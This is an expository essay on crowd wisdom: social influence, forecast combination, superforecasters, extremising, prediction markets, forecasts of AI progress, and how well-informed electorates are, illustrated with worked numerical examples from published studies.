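Copying others can make individual voters more accurate but the majority less accurate. Suppose eleven people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they vote independently, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time. If only the first three vote independently and the other eight copy whichever option is ahead, each of the eight is right 65 per cent of the time, up from 60. But the majority's accuracy falls from 75 to 65 per cent, because the first three votes determine the group's decision.

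On questions that most people got wrong alone, however, influence helped online groups of 100. Their majorities were correct 30 per cent of the time when people could see earlier answers, compared with 9 per cent when they answered independently. Condorcet's theorem implies that when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger independent crowd is more likely to choose the wrong answer by majority, whereas a few lucky early votes can lead later voters to the right one. The evidence that influence helps is weaker, since the experiment included few such questions and online groups of 15 showed no benefit.

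Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices* (2025), offer a model that explains why the order of events matters so much. In it, a person's chance of choosing the right option is:

(1 − w) × (chance of being right alone) + w × S(x)

Here w is the weight the person gives to other people's choices, and x is the share of others who chose the right option. S(x) is a curve that exaggerates majorities. In the version they use, S is 69 per cent when x is 60 per cent.

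Suppose people deciding alone are right 60 per cent of the time. If w is 0.3, a large group settles at about 66 per cent right. If w is 0.8, it settles at 91 per cent right when the starting share is above about 47 per cent, and at 14 per cent right when it is below. A large group in which everyone first votes independently will almost always start near 60 per cent, so letting people revise their votes then helps. When people vote in sequence, the starting share depends on only one or two votes and can easily fall below 47 per cent.

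Yang and Grenier looked for this split in data from four published experiments, including both of Frey and van de Rijt's. They report that on questions that 40 to 60 per cent of people answered correctly alone, groups in some of the experiments did divide into mostly right and mostly wrong ones. The model was built to explain existing results, so new experiments would be a stronger test of it.

Most of the disagreement between the experiments comes from these differences in procedure. Lorenz measured the group's accuracy, while Farrell measured the individual's. Becker's participants wrote down an estimate before seeing anyone else's, but most of Frey and van de Rijt's could not. Participants in the consensus condition of the thousand-question experiment also answered in sequence, and the effects of poor early answers persisted there too. Influence is most likely to help when people first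 commit to their own answer and when those who stick to their answers tend to be right.

### Discussion in small groups

None of these participants could explain their reasons to each other. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) let people discuss their answers. They asked an audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer, and finally gave revised answers of their own. The average of the groups' agreed answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the first individual answers. Averaging the answers of as few as four groups was more accurate than averaging those of the whole crowd of individuals.

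Twenty people in four discussion groups can only beat a crowd of thousands if the crowd has a shared bias. Suppose this bias makes the crowd's average miss by 6. If discussion reduces the bias to 3, and the groups' remaining errors are independent with a standard deviation of 8, the average of the four groups has an expected squared error of 9 + 64 ÷ 4 = 25, so it typically misses by 5. The groups' average can beat the crowd's even if no single group is very accurate, as long as discussion removes some of the bias and the groups don't influence one another.

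Discussion might do this in at least two ways. One member may work out the height of the tower from the number of floors in a building of similar size, and the others may follow the reasoning. Or the group may talk a member out of a wild guess, which would help an average in the same way as using the median. Comparing the two averages doesn't show which happened. The people in the comparison had also already answered alone, so it doesn't support holding meetings in which the chair speaks first.

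### Choosing a select crowd

Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, propose taking account of how much each person resists other people's estimates. This resistance is only a rough sign of knowledge. Past accuracy is a more direct sign where a record exists.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, tested a rule that needs only a short track record: rank people by a sign of ability, such as their accuracy on several recent questions, and take a plain average of the top five or so. Using simulations and 90 existing data sets, they compared this select crowd with the whole crowd and with the single best-ranked person. The select crowd did well across a wide range of settings, while the whole crowd and the single person each did well in some and badly in others. In further experiments, people disliked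 relying on the average of a whole crowd but were willing to use that of a select crowd.

Small, select crowds do better than the whole crowd mainly when the less skilled members share a bias. Suppose a crowd of 50 has ten skilled people, whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 4, and 40 others, whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 8. If nobody is biased, the whole crowd's average has an expected squared error of about 1.1, compared with 3.2 for the average of five skilled people. If the 40 also tend to guess 3 too high, the whole crowd's figure rises to 6.8, and the five skilled people do better.

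Choosing a select group by past record also requires that the record identify skilled people accurately enough. In the biased crowd, a group of four skilled members and one unskilled member still has a lower expected squared error, 5.5, than the whole crowd. With three skilled and two unskilled members, the error rises to 8.5, which is worse than the whole crowd's. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri ask whether smart groups can be identified in advance in a large prediction contest that involves both skill and luck. Researchers have studied this problem at length in forecasting tournaments.

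### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Past accuracy does not help with a question unlike any that people have answered before. Discussion is not always enough either. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, groups using a version of the Delphi method easily went wrong when a question suggested a compelling but wrong answer.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way to find the right answer to such questions without knowing who the experts are. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how many others will say yes, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

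Suppose 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 per cent would say yes if it were not. Everyone knows these two figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, and at first they consider both possibilities equally likely. Each person then treats their own hunch as evidence.

| | Share of people | Chance they give that Philadelphia is the capital | Predicted share saying yes |
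|---|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 60% | 0.6 | 78% |
| Say no | 40% | 0.2 | 66% |
| Average prediction | | | 73% |

On average, people expect 73 per cent to say "yes", but only 60 per cent do. "No" gets 40 per cent of the vote instead of the predicted 27, so the rule correctly chooses "no" even though most people voted "yes". Each person's prediction is a weighted average of 90 and 60, so the average prediction must be above 60 as long as anyone thinks Philadelphia might be the capital. If Philadelphia were the capital, the average prediction would be below 90 and "yes" would be the surprisingly popular answer.

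The rule still gives everyone equal weight, but it uses more information than a vote, so a minority can win. Prelec and colleagues tested it on state capitals, general knowledge, doctors' judgments of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. They report about 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting.

The calculation depends on people predicting others' answers realistically. Suppose the 40 per cent who say no assume that nearly everyone knows about Harrisburg, and predict that only 10 per cent will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" falls to 51 per cent. Since 60 per cent actually say yes, that answer is now surprisingly popular, and the rule wrongly selects it. This could easily happen when people mostly know others who think as they do.

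Predicting the future is also a harder test than trivia, because no group of insiders already has the answer. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowd predictions?*, used the rule to forecast American football games, basketball games and the 2018 midterm elections. It did slightly better than other methods when they applied it to people who had shown their knowledge on a test. This advantage was much smaller than in the original experiments, and it required the kind of expertise check that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

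People who care about the outcome could also cheat by giving false predictions. Someone who wants "no" to win can predict that hardly anyone will choose it, which makes its actual support look more surprising.

### Trivia and policy

Cheating was rarely a problem in these experiments because participants had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. Lorenz and colleagues designed their payments so that misleading others brought no benefit, but they still had to remove four estimates that students seem to have entered for fun, including absurdly large ones meant to test how far the group's average would rise. Voters deciding on a tax or a road have stronger reasons to exaggerate than these students did.

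The researchers also chose questions that crowds had a fair chance of getting right. Simoiu and colleagues avoided questions that everyone or no one could be expected to answer, and Frey and van de Rijt's main analysis left out questions that most people got wrong on their own. The effect of influence depends heavily on whether people start out more often right than wrong, which an experimenter can check against an answer key. A town deciding whether a new road will reduce traffic can't check this until the road has been open for some time. By then the forecast may have affected the result, because more people will drive on the road if they expect it to be empty.

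Some of the findings should carry over to the factual part of such decisions. A council that needs to know how much a bus tax would raise could ask its members to write down estimates before the meeting, discuss them in several separate groups and then take the median of the groups' answers. The experiments give some reason to expect this to produce a better estimate than asking members in turn to state their estimates aloud.

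The experiments provide no similar guidance on whether the buses are worth the money. Lorenz and colleagues avoided questions about topics such as abortion and nuclear power because, without a correct answer, they couldn't have told whether influence made the group wiser. In the bus-tax vote, an experiment could show whether Carla's estimate of the revenue improved after she talked to Ann, but not whether Ben was right to change his mind about keeping his money.

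## Crowds against experts in forecasting tournaments, surveys and markets

Forecasting is a harder test of crowds than trivia, because nobody knows the answer yet. Forecasters also face similar questions year after year, so we can check whether the people who do well one year do well the next.

### Economists and their average

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks a panel of economists to predict US output, inflation, unemployment and other figures. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari took 8,650 sets of forecasts from the survey and compared each panel's mean with its members' own forecasts. The mean beat every member in only 1.7 per cent of cases and most members in 66.8 per cent.

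Reia and Fontanari then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose guesses varied just as much but scattered evenly around the true value. The mean of these guesses beat every member in 16.3 per cent of cases and most members in 99.8 per cent. They conclude that real crowds have their reputation because people selectively notice and retell the successes.

Their count is a useful corrective, but it ignores the size of the errors. In one case, about 85 per cent of a panel of 39 economists beat the mean because four members made wildly wrong forecasts. Someone who picked one economist at random would probably have beaten the mean, but would have had about a one in ten chance of picking one of those four.

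The simulation also doesn't show that economists have a lasting bias. Reia and Fontanari tested whether each panel's mean was close enough to the truth to have come from unbiased, independent forecasters, and 85 per cent of the means failed. But a recession that nobody foresaw would make the whole panel miss in the same direction, even if the panel's errors cancelled out over the decades. In a panel of 37, about the average size for forecasts of national output, unbiased forecasters whose errors had a correlation of 0.74 would fail the test just as often.

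Greater disagreement among the economists was a mild sign that their mean forecast would be further off. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.31 for forecasts of current output and only 0.14 for forecasts a year ahead.

Some of the shared error is predictable. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, revisit a 1969 example in which Bates and Granger averaged two statistical forecasts of the miles flown by airline passengers in each month of 1953. The two forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their average had one of 150. Liu and Vasnev noticed that when the average was too low one month, it was often too low the next. They added half of each month's error to the following month's forecast, which reduced the mean squared error to 103.

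In March, for instance, the average was 21 too low. Raising the April forecast by half that amount, 10.5, cut April's miss from 20 to 9.5. The same rule increased May's miss from 3 to 13 because the run of low forecasts had ended.

Liu and Vasnev report that adding half of the last error often improved the economists' mean forecasts substantially, though the benefit mostly disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead. In their simulations, the correction made forecasts worse once errors stopped persisting, so a forecaster who uses it is assuming that the recent pattern of errors will continue.

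### The forecast combination puzzle

Bates and Granger worked out the weights that minimise the expected squared error of a combined forecast when the individual forecasts are unbiased. In practice, a plain average has often beaten such weighted averages, even though it gives a careless economist as much weight as a careful one. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

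*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and finds that simple combinations are still hard to beat. In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* quotes a 2013 study that found "only a very modest case" for anything other than equal weighting in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters.

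The usual explanation is that nobody knows the best weights, and estimating them adds error. The table shows the expected squared error of the combined forecast for two pairs of forecasters whose errors are unbiased and independent. The last column uses weights estimated from each person's last 20 errors.

| Variances of the two forecasters' errors | Equal weights | Best weights | Estimated weights |
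|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.33 |
| 1 and 9 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

In the first pair, even perfect weights would improve on the plain average by only about 1 per cent, and noise in the estimated weights reduces accuracy by more than that. The estimated weights would need a record of about 78 past errors, or almost twenty years of quarterly forecasts, to match the plain average. In the second pair, the difference in skill is so large that rough estimates are good enough.

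The problem is worse in real panels, because the best weights also depend on how the forecasters' errors are correlated. With 37 economists, that means estimating 703 variances and covariances. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in estimates like these and support the common advice to ignore the covariances. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) discusses evidence that estimated weights are often further from the best weights than equal weights are. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, add that estimating the weights can bias the combination even if every forecast in it is unbiased.

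Some researchers don't blame the weights. When forecasts come from statistical models, the models' own settings must also be estimated, and *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that the resulting variation can easily swamp the effect of changing the weights. If so, a better set of weights may exist but be very hard to detect in a test. Liu and Vasnev offer a third explanation, that the standard method for estimating weights handles persistent errors badly. When they corrected for the most recent error, weighted combinations that had done poorly became competitive.

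These explanations can all be true of different data. Equal weights remain the safer choice unless a long record shows that some people are much better forecasters than others. Such large differences in skill are more likely among thousands of volunteers in an open tournament than among economists on a professional panel, who have similar training and read the same statistics.

### The Good Judgment Project

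In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project won. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe its first two years, which covered 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. More than 2,000 people took part in the first year. They were not representative of the public, since all had at least a bachelor's degree and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

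Participants gave probabilities and could update them until a question closed. The project graded each forecast with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and the result, counted as 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 2, and a 50 per cent forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 either way.

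*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) points out that this rule rewards people for reporting what they really believe. If you think an event is 75 per cent likely and say so, your expected score is 0.375. Saying either 50 or 100 per cent would give you a worse expected score of 0.5.

The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. After the first year it took the top 2 per cent of forecasters, called them "superforecasters", and put them into five teams of twelve. The table gives average scores in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month. They are the scores of individual forecasters, before any averaging of forecasts.

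| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters' results did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as we would expect if they had only been lucky in the first. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reports the same for a further year. Some people are better at forecasting than others, and a year of scored questions is enough to find many of them. A year of questions is a much longer record than the handful used to pick select crowds in the laboratory.

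The share of the gap that comes from selection is harder to estimate, because superforecasters also worked with one another and updated far more often, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. To isolate selection, the project would have had to leave some of its best forecasters working alone. Training had a smaller but well-tested effect. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent across four years of tournaments.

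Even the best-prepared groups could all be wrong. One question was whether a clash involving government forces would kill at least one civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Good forecasters started at about 20 per cent and lowered their estimates as months passed without incident. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, the same as a constant forecast of 15 per cent, while untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31.

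The project then used an algorithm to combine its forecasts. According to Mellers and colleagues, the best version gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts, and pushed the average away from 50 per cent. *Forecasting Tournaments* lists the algorithm, training, teamwork and the selection of top forecasters among the reasons the project beat a simple average of the crowd.

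### Why the average should be more extreme

Three people each think there is a 70 per cent chance that a mayor will resign this year, so their average is 70 per cent. If they all based their estimates on the same newspaper article, 70 per cent is also a sensible answer for the group. But if one has seen the town's accounts, another knows that the mayor has rented a flat abroad, and the third has heard that his deputy is preparing a campaign, somebody who knew all three things would be far more confident than any of them.

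Suppose each forecaster would have said 50 per cent without their piece of evidence, and the three pieces are independent given whether the mayor resigns. A probability of 70 per cent means odds of 7 to 3, so each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they multiply the odds by (7/3)³, or about 12.7, which gives a probability of 93 per cent.

*Extremising* means moving an average towards 0 or 1 to make up for this. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula:

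new probability = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the average forecast, and a sets the strength of the push. The formula raises the odds to the power a, so an a of 1 changes nothing. If a is 3, an average of 70 per cent becomes 93 per cent, as in the example with three separate pieces of evidence. If a is 2.5, the same average becomes 89 per cent.

Their second reason is that errors near the ends of the probability scale pull the average towards the middle. Suppose the right forecast is 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, and two people misjudge the odds by a factor of three in opposite directions. One says 96 per cent (27 to 1) and the other says 75 per cent (3 to 1). Their average is 86 per cent, because there is less room for error above 90 than below it. This effect doesn't shift the median of a large crowd, but the first one does, because nearly everyone lacks evidence that somebody else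 has and so makes a more cautious forecast.

Baron and colleagues tried the formula on 80 two-outcome questions from the tournament's first year. They split the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise and looked for the value of a that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasters | Combined by | Best a | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert half | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
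| More expert half | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert half | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert half | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits the theory. Forecasts from people who considered themselves less expert needed more extremising, presumably because these people thought they were missing more information, and medians needed less than means. The measured gains of 21 per cent for the experts' mean and 29 per cent for the other half's are probably too large, because Baron and colleagues chose each a on the same questions they used to measure the improvement. They also left out one question that seemed misleading, on which the average was on the wrong side of 50 per cent and extremising would have made it less accurate.

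Moving a forecast from 70 to 89 per cent improves the Brier score by about 0.16 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.61 if it doesn't. The change therefore improves the average score only if such events happen more than about 80 per cent of the time.

Individual forecasters in the tournament tended to be slightly overconfident, but the average of their forecasts was underconfident. This can happen because each person's confidence is based on their own evidence, while the average draws on everyone's, which can justify more confidence. Liu and Vasnev cite research that found a similar pattern among economists, in which individual forecasters typically overreacted to news while their average forecast underreacted.

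Competition can have an effect like extremising. Wang and colleagues describe an analysis of contests with a single winner, in which forecasters do best by exaggerating what only they know. This exaggeration makes the plain average more accurate, because averaging otherwise dilutes each person's private evidence.

The formula also assumes that everyone would start from 50 per cent before seeing any evidence. If mayors in this town resign in nine years out of ten, people who say 70 per cent have seen evidence that this one will stay. Combining three independent pieces of such evidence would lower the probability to 14 per cent, but the formula would raise it to 93 per cent. Extremising therefore works best when the starting probability is close to 50 per cent, or when someone has measured how far to adjust forecasts on similar questions.

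### Weighting people by what they add

Even a long record of past scores can mislead, because the most accurate forecasters may all know the same things. David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed scoring each forecaster by contribution instead, measured as the difference between the crowd's score with and without that person. Forecasters who make the crowd worse get no weight, and the rest are weighted by their contribution.

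Imagine that Dora, Emil and Farid forecast two events, both of which happen.

| | First event | Second event | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 90% | 40% | 0.370 |
| Emil | 90% | 40% | 0.370 |
| Farid | 40% | 75% | 0.423 |
| Mean of all three | 73% | 52% | 0.305 |
| Mean without Farid | 90% | 40% | 0.370 |
| Mean without Dora | 65% | 58% | 0.303 |

Farid has the worst score but contributes the most, because he is right where the other two are wrong. Davis-Stober and colleagues found the same advantage in adding a less skilled person whose errors are in the opposite direction.

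Budescu and Chen tested the method on more than a thousand forecasters from the IARPA tournament, and it beat both the plain average and an average weighted by individual accuracy. It also did well on the European Central Bank's survey, where the earlier study had found little reason to abandon equal weights.

The method has a weakness in small groups. Removing either Dora or Emil improves the crowd's score very slightly, so both would get a weight of zero. That would leave only Farid, whose score is much worse than the crowd's. Near-duplicates matter less in a crowd of a thousand, but the contributions are still estimated from past questions, so they partly reflect luck.

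### Markets

In a prediction market, people bet on an event by trading contracts that pay, say, £1 if it happens. If the contract trades at 63p, traders collectively treat the event as about 63 per cent likely. People who stake more money have more influence on the price, so a market does not weight everyone equally.

Suppose one trader has £900 and thinks an event is 60 per cent likely, while another has £100 and thinks it is 90 per cent likely. If each bets to maximise the long-run growth of their money, a contract paying £1 if the event happens will settle at 63p, the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. An equal-weight average would be 75 per cent. If the event happens, the second trader's money grows to £143 and the first trader's shrinks to £857. If it doesn't, the second trader is left with £27. Traders who are often right gain wealth over time, so their beliefs get more weight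 in the price.

In 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported on more than 2,400 people whom the Good Judgment Project had randomly assigned to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the average for underconfidence, the forecasts of people who worked in teams were more accurate than the market prices. Most of the market's advantage over a simple poll therefore seems to come from features that can be added to a poll.

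Markets give more influence to people who have more money, as well as to people who know more. If a third trader brings £500 to the market above and bets as though the event had a 5 per cent chance, the price falls from 63p to 44p. She will probably lose money, since she will be left with only £57 if the event happens. But a campaign might accept that loss to make its opponent look likely to lose.

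Other traders can profit by correcting a manipulated price, but they may not do so quickly. In 2025 the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi published a field experiment in which they made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold and then followed the prices. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities. People trade with play money on Manifold, so they had less incentive to correct a wrong price than traders on a real-money exchange.

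### When bettors share a bias

Betting real money doesn't stop a crowd from being wrong when the same wrong answer tempts all its members. Joseph Simmons and colleagues showed this in 2011 with American football fans, who bet more than $20,000 over a season. The fans bet against a *point spread*, the margin by which the favourite must win for a bet on it to pay. A fair spread makes bets on either team equally good. The researchers raised the spreads so that bets on the favourites would lose more often than not.

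The crowd kept choosing the favourites even when the researchers had told people about the change, and did so more often as the season went on. Most fans know which team is better, and this comes to mind so easily that they mistake it for an answer to the harder question about the spread. When Simmons and colleagues instead asked people to estimate how many points each team would win or lose by, the crowd's predictions were no longer biased.

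A majority vote makes this kind of bias worse. If favourites cover the spread 45 per cent of the time and each fan picks the favourite 60 per cent of the time, regardless of the game, a single fan is right 49 per cent of the time. The majority of a large crowd picks the favourite in every game, so it is right only 45 per cent of the time.

Davis-Stober and colleagues called this same sports-betting crowd wise. Both judgments can be right, because a crowd can have a smaller squared error than its members and still be a bad guide to betting.

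### Forecasters, models and the progress of AI

Language models now make forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark, ForecastBench, in which it asks models and people the same questions about future events. In the first results, from 2024, the median superforecaster was more accurate than the best model, and the median of a group from the general public did about as well as that model. Professional forecasters on the website Metaculus also beat teams of AI bots in contests in late 2024 and early 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results don't show who forecasts better now.

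Human crowds have found the speed of that improvement hard to predict. In 2022 the institute held a forecasting tournament for superforecasters and specialists, whose questions included whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this about a 2 per cent chance and the AI specialists about 9 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that models later reached on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

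The specialists did better here than the superforecasters, who were chosen for their general forecasting record. But both groups erred in the same direction, and questions about AI progress are so closely related that several misses may reflect a single mistake. Reweighting the superforecasters' answers would not have helped much if nearly all of them thought gold was very unlikely. Extremising would have made their combined forecast worse. With an a of 2.5, their 2 per cent becomes less than one in ten thousand.

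## What the record of electorates shows

We can score forecasters against events, but we have no set of correct answers for scoring voters. A ballot usually combines a judgment about what each candidate will do with a preference about what they should do, as in the bus-tax vote. Political scientists have therefore tested electorates indirectly, by estimating how people would vote if they knew more and by looking at what voters reward governments for.

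Surveys have long found that most voters know little about politics. *The American Voter*, a 1960 study that Larry Bartels describes in *The Irrational Electorate*, found that many people had heard of few, if any, of the main policy issues. But Bartels points out that this ignorance matters only if it changes how people vote, and that individual mistakes might disappear in a total of 120 million votes.

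### The miracle of aggregation

The hope that these mistakes will cancel out is called the "miracle of aggregation". The political scientist Philip Converse set out the idea in 1990, and Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended a version of it in *The Rational Public* (1992). They argued that public opinion as a whole is well organised and responds sensibly to events, even though neither is true of many individuals' opinions.

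Suppose a million people choose between two candidates. Only 10,000 of them know which candidate is better, and the other 990,000 toss coins. The better candidate can expect 495,000 votes from the coin-tossers, give or take about 500, plus all 10,000 informed votes. That makes about 505,000, so the informed 1 per cent almost certainly decide the election.

Now suppose the uninformed lean slightly towards the worse candidate and split 51 to 49. The worse candidate gets 504,900 votes and wins by 9,800. More generally, let k be the informed share of the electorate and q the share of informed voters who back the better candidate. If the uninformed give that candidate a share of ½ − d, the better candidate loses when

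d > k(q − ½) ÷ (1 − k)

| Informed share of voters | Informed voters who back the better candidate | Lean among the uninformed that cancels their effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 100% | 5.6 points |
| 10% | 70% | 2.2 points |
| 30% | 70% | 8.6 points |

The formula doesn't include the size of the electorate, because adding voters doesn't reduce a bias they share. Bartels thinks such biases are likely, since millions of people can misunderstand the same fact or see the same campaign advertisement.

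### How people would vote if they knew more

Researchers measure the lean by comparing informed and uninformed voters who are otherwise similar. Ahlstrom-Vij (2023), in *Political Knowledge*, describes the usual method. A survey records each person's vote, score on a short political quiz, and characteristics such as income and age. A statistical model estimates how votes vary with quiz scores and these characteristics. The researcher then changes everyone's quiz score to full marks, keeps their other characteristics the same, and uses the model to predict how they would have voted.

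For example, a city votes on a new rail line, and homeowners and renters each make up half the electorate.

| | Pass the quiz | Support among those who pass | Support among those who fail | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 60% | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| Renters | 20% | 70% | 50% | 54% |

The line fails with 45 per cent of the vote. If everybody voted like the informed members of their own group, it would pass with 55 per cent. Counting only the people who passed the quiz would give 47.5 per cent, because three quarters of them are homeowners.

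In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Bartels applied this kind of method to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He reports that individual voters' chances of backing a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points, on average, from what they would have been with full information. For whole elections, the average difference was only 3 points, so most of the individual deviations cancelled out. The remainder mainly helped incumbents, who did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Democrats did almost 2 points better.

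A shift of 3 points from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 6 points, enough to reverse many elections. Ahlstrom-Vij collects later estimates from other countries and adds one for the UK's referendum on leaving the European Union.

| What the researchers studied | Average effect of full information |
|---|---|
| Six Canadian elections | 2.3 points, with a different outcome likely in one |
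| Six Swedish elections | 2.7 points towards parties of the right, with a different outcome likely in two |
| European Parliament elections in three countries | 3.5 points |
| The UK's 2016 referendum | 4.3 points |
| Opinions on policy in US surveys | 6.5 points |

The last row comes from Scott Althaus, who applied the method in 1998 to opinion surveys from 1988 and 1992 and extended the work in a 2003 book. In his estimates, a fully informed public would be less conservative on social, environmental and equal-rights issues but more conservative on morality and the limits of government. On questions about how government should work, full information changed the collective preference nearly half the time.

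These studies compare how people voted with how the same people would supposedly have voted if they had known more. This allows for differences in what people want, and it doesn't assume that any candidate or policy is objectively best.

### What the controls leave out

The method's main weakness is that it attributes any difference between informed and uninformed people to information, unless the survey measured something else that explains it.

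In the rail example, suppose that 80 per cent of renters who commute by train support the line, compared with 40 per cent of other renters, regardless of how much they know. Train commuters follow transport news, so they make up three quarters of the renters who pass the quiz and one quarter of those who fail. Support is therefore 70 per cent among renters who pass and 50 per cent among those who fail, as in the table. Teaching renters the facts would change none of their votes. If information does affect homeowners, full information would raise overall support to 47 per cent, and the line would still fail. But a researcher whose survey didn't ask how people travel would predict 55 per cent.

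Ahlstrom-Vij argues that controlling for income, gender and ethnicity preserves the knowledge people gain from experiences such as hardship or racism, because these experiences correlate with those characteristics. This helps only when an unmeasured experience correlates closely with something the survey did measure. Quiz scores may also partly reflect general cognitive ability, which more information wouldn't change.

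The political scientist Matthew Levendusky reanalysed the relationship and concluded that the effects of general political information are "much smaller than previous estimates suggest", as quoted in *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought* (2011). The figures of 2 to 6 points are therefore better read as the effect information might have if the controls capture everything else that matters.

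Another objection, from Arthur Lupia, is that the quiz questions reflect what academics, journalists and political insiders think citizens ought to know. A voter may have no use for the name of the Chief Justice. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that knowing the answer to a question can be a good sign of political knowledge without being useful in itself, much as a symptom can help a doctor diagnose a disease.

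Bryan Caplan used a similar method in his 2007 book on voters' economic beliefs. He compared the answers of about 1,500 Americans with those of 250 economists in a 1996 survey. When asked why petrol prices had risen, for example, most of the public blamed oil companies seeking more profit, while most economists chose supply and demand. Caplan then estimated what the public would believe if they had an economist's training but kept their own income, job security, party and ideology. Most of the gap remained, and he attributed it to four biases among the public: distrust of markets, distrust of foreigners, a tendency to value jobs over output, and pessimism about the economy.

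The controls answer the objection that economists favour free markets only because they are rich or conservative. They can't rule out a bias that economists acquire from their training, because Caplan counts the effect of that training as knowledge. His conclusion is strongest where economists have good evidence, and weaker where the question also involves values, such as how much unemployment is acceptable in return for cheaper goods.

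### What voters reward

Another way to test voters is to see which government actions win votes. Disasters suit this test because governments don't choose when they happen and researchers can estimate the damage in dollars. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. The model accounted for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year.

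Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's share of the vote there by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness had an estimated effect close to zero.

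The cost figures show why this matters:

- **Relief:** an extra 1 per cent over four years costs about $122 million. It raises the party's vote by about 0.0045 points, or 4,500 votes out of 100 million, at a cost of about $27,000 per vote.
- **Preparedness:** an extra 1 per cent over two election cycles costs about $6.7 million. It reduces damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent of $47 billion, or $49.4 million, which is $7.37 for each dollar spent.

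Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness is worth about $15 in total, because the benefits continue beyond one election. A president could spend a million dollars on relief and gain about 37 votes, or spend it on preparedness and prevent about $7 million of damage in one election cycle but gain no votes.

The $7.37 figure is uncertain, since the margin of error in the underlying estimate implies a range from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average over past projects, and further projects might be less effective if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. But even the bottom of the range suggests that preparedness was worth more than it cost.

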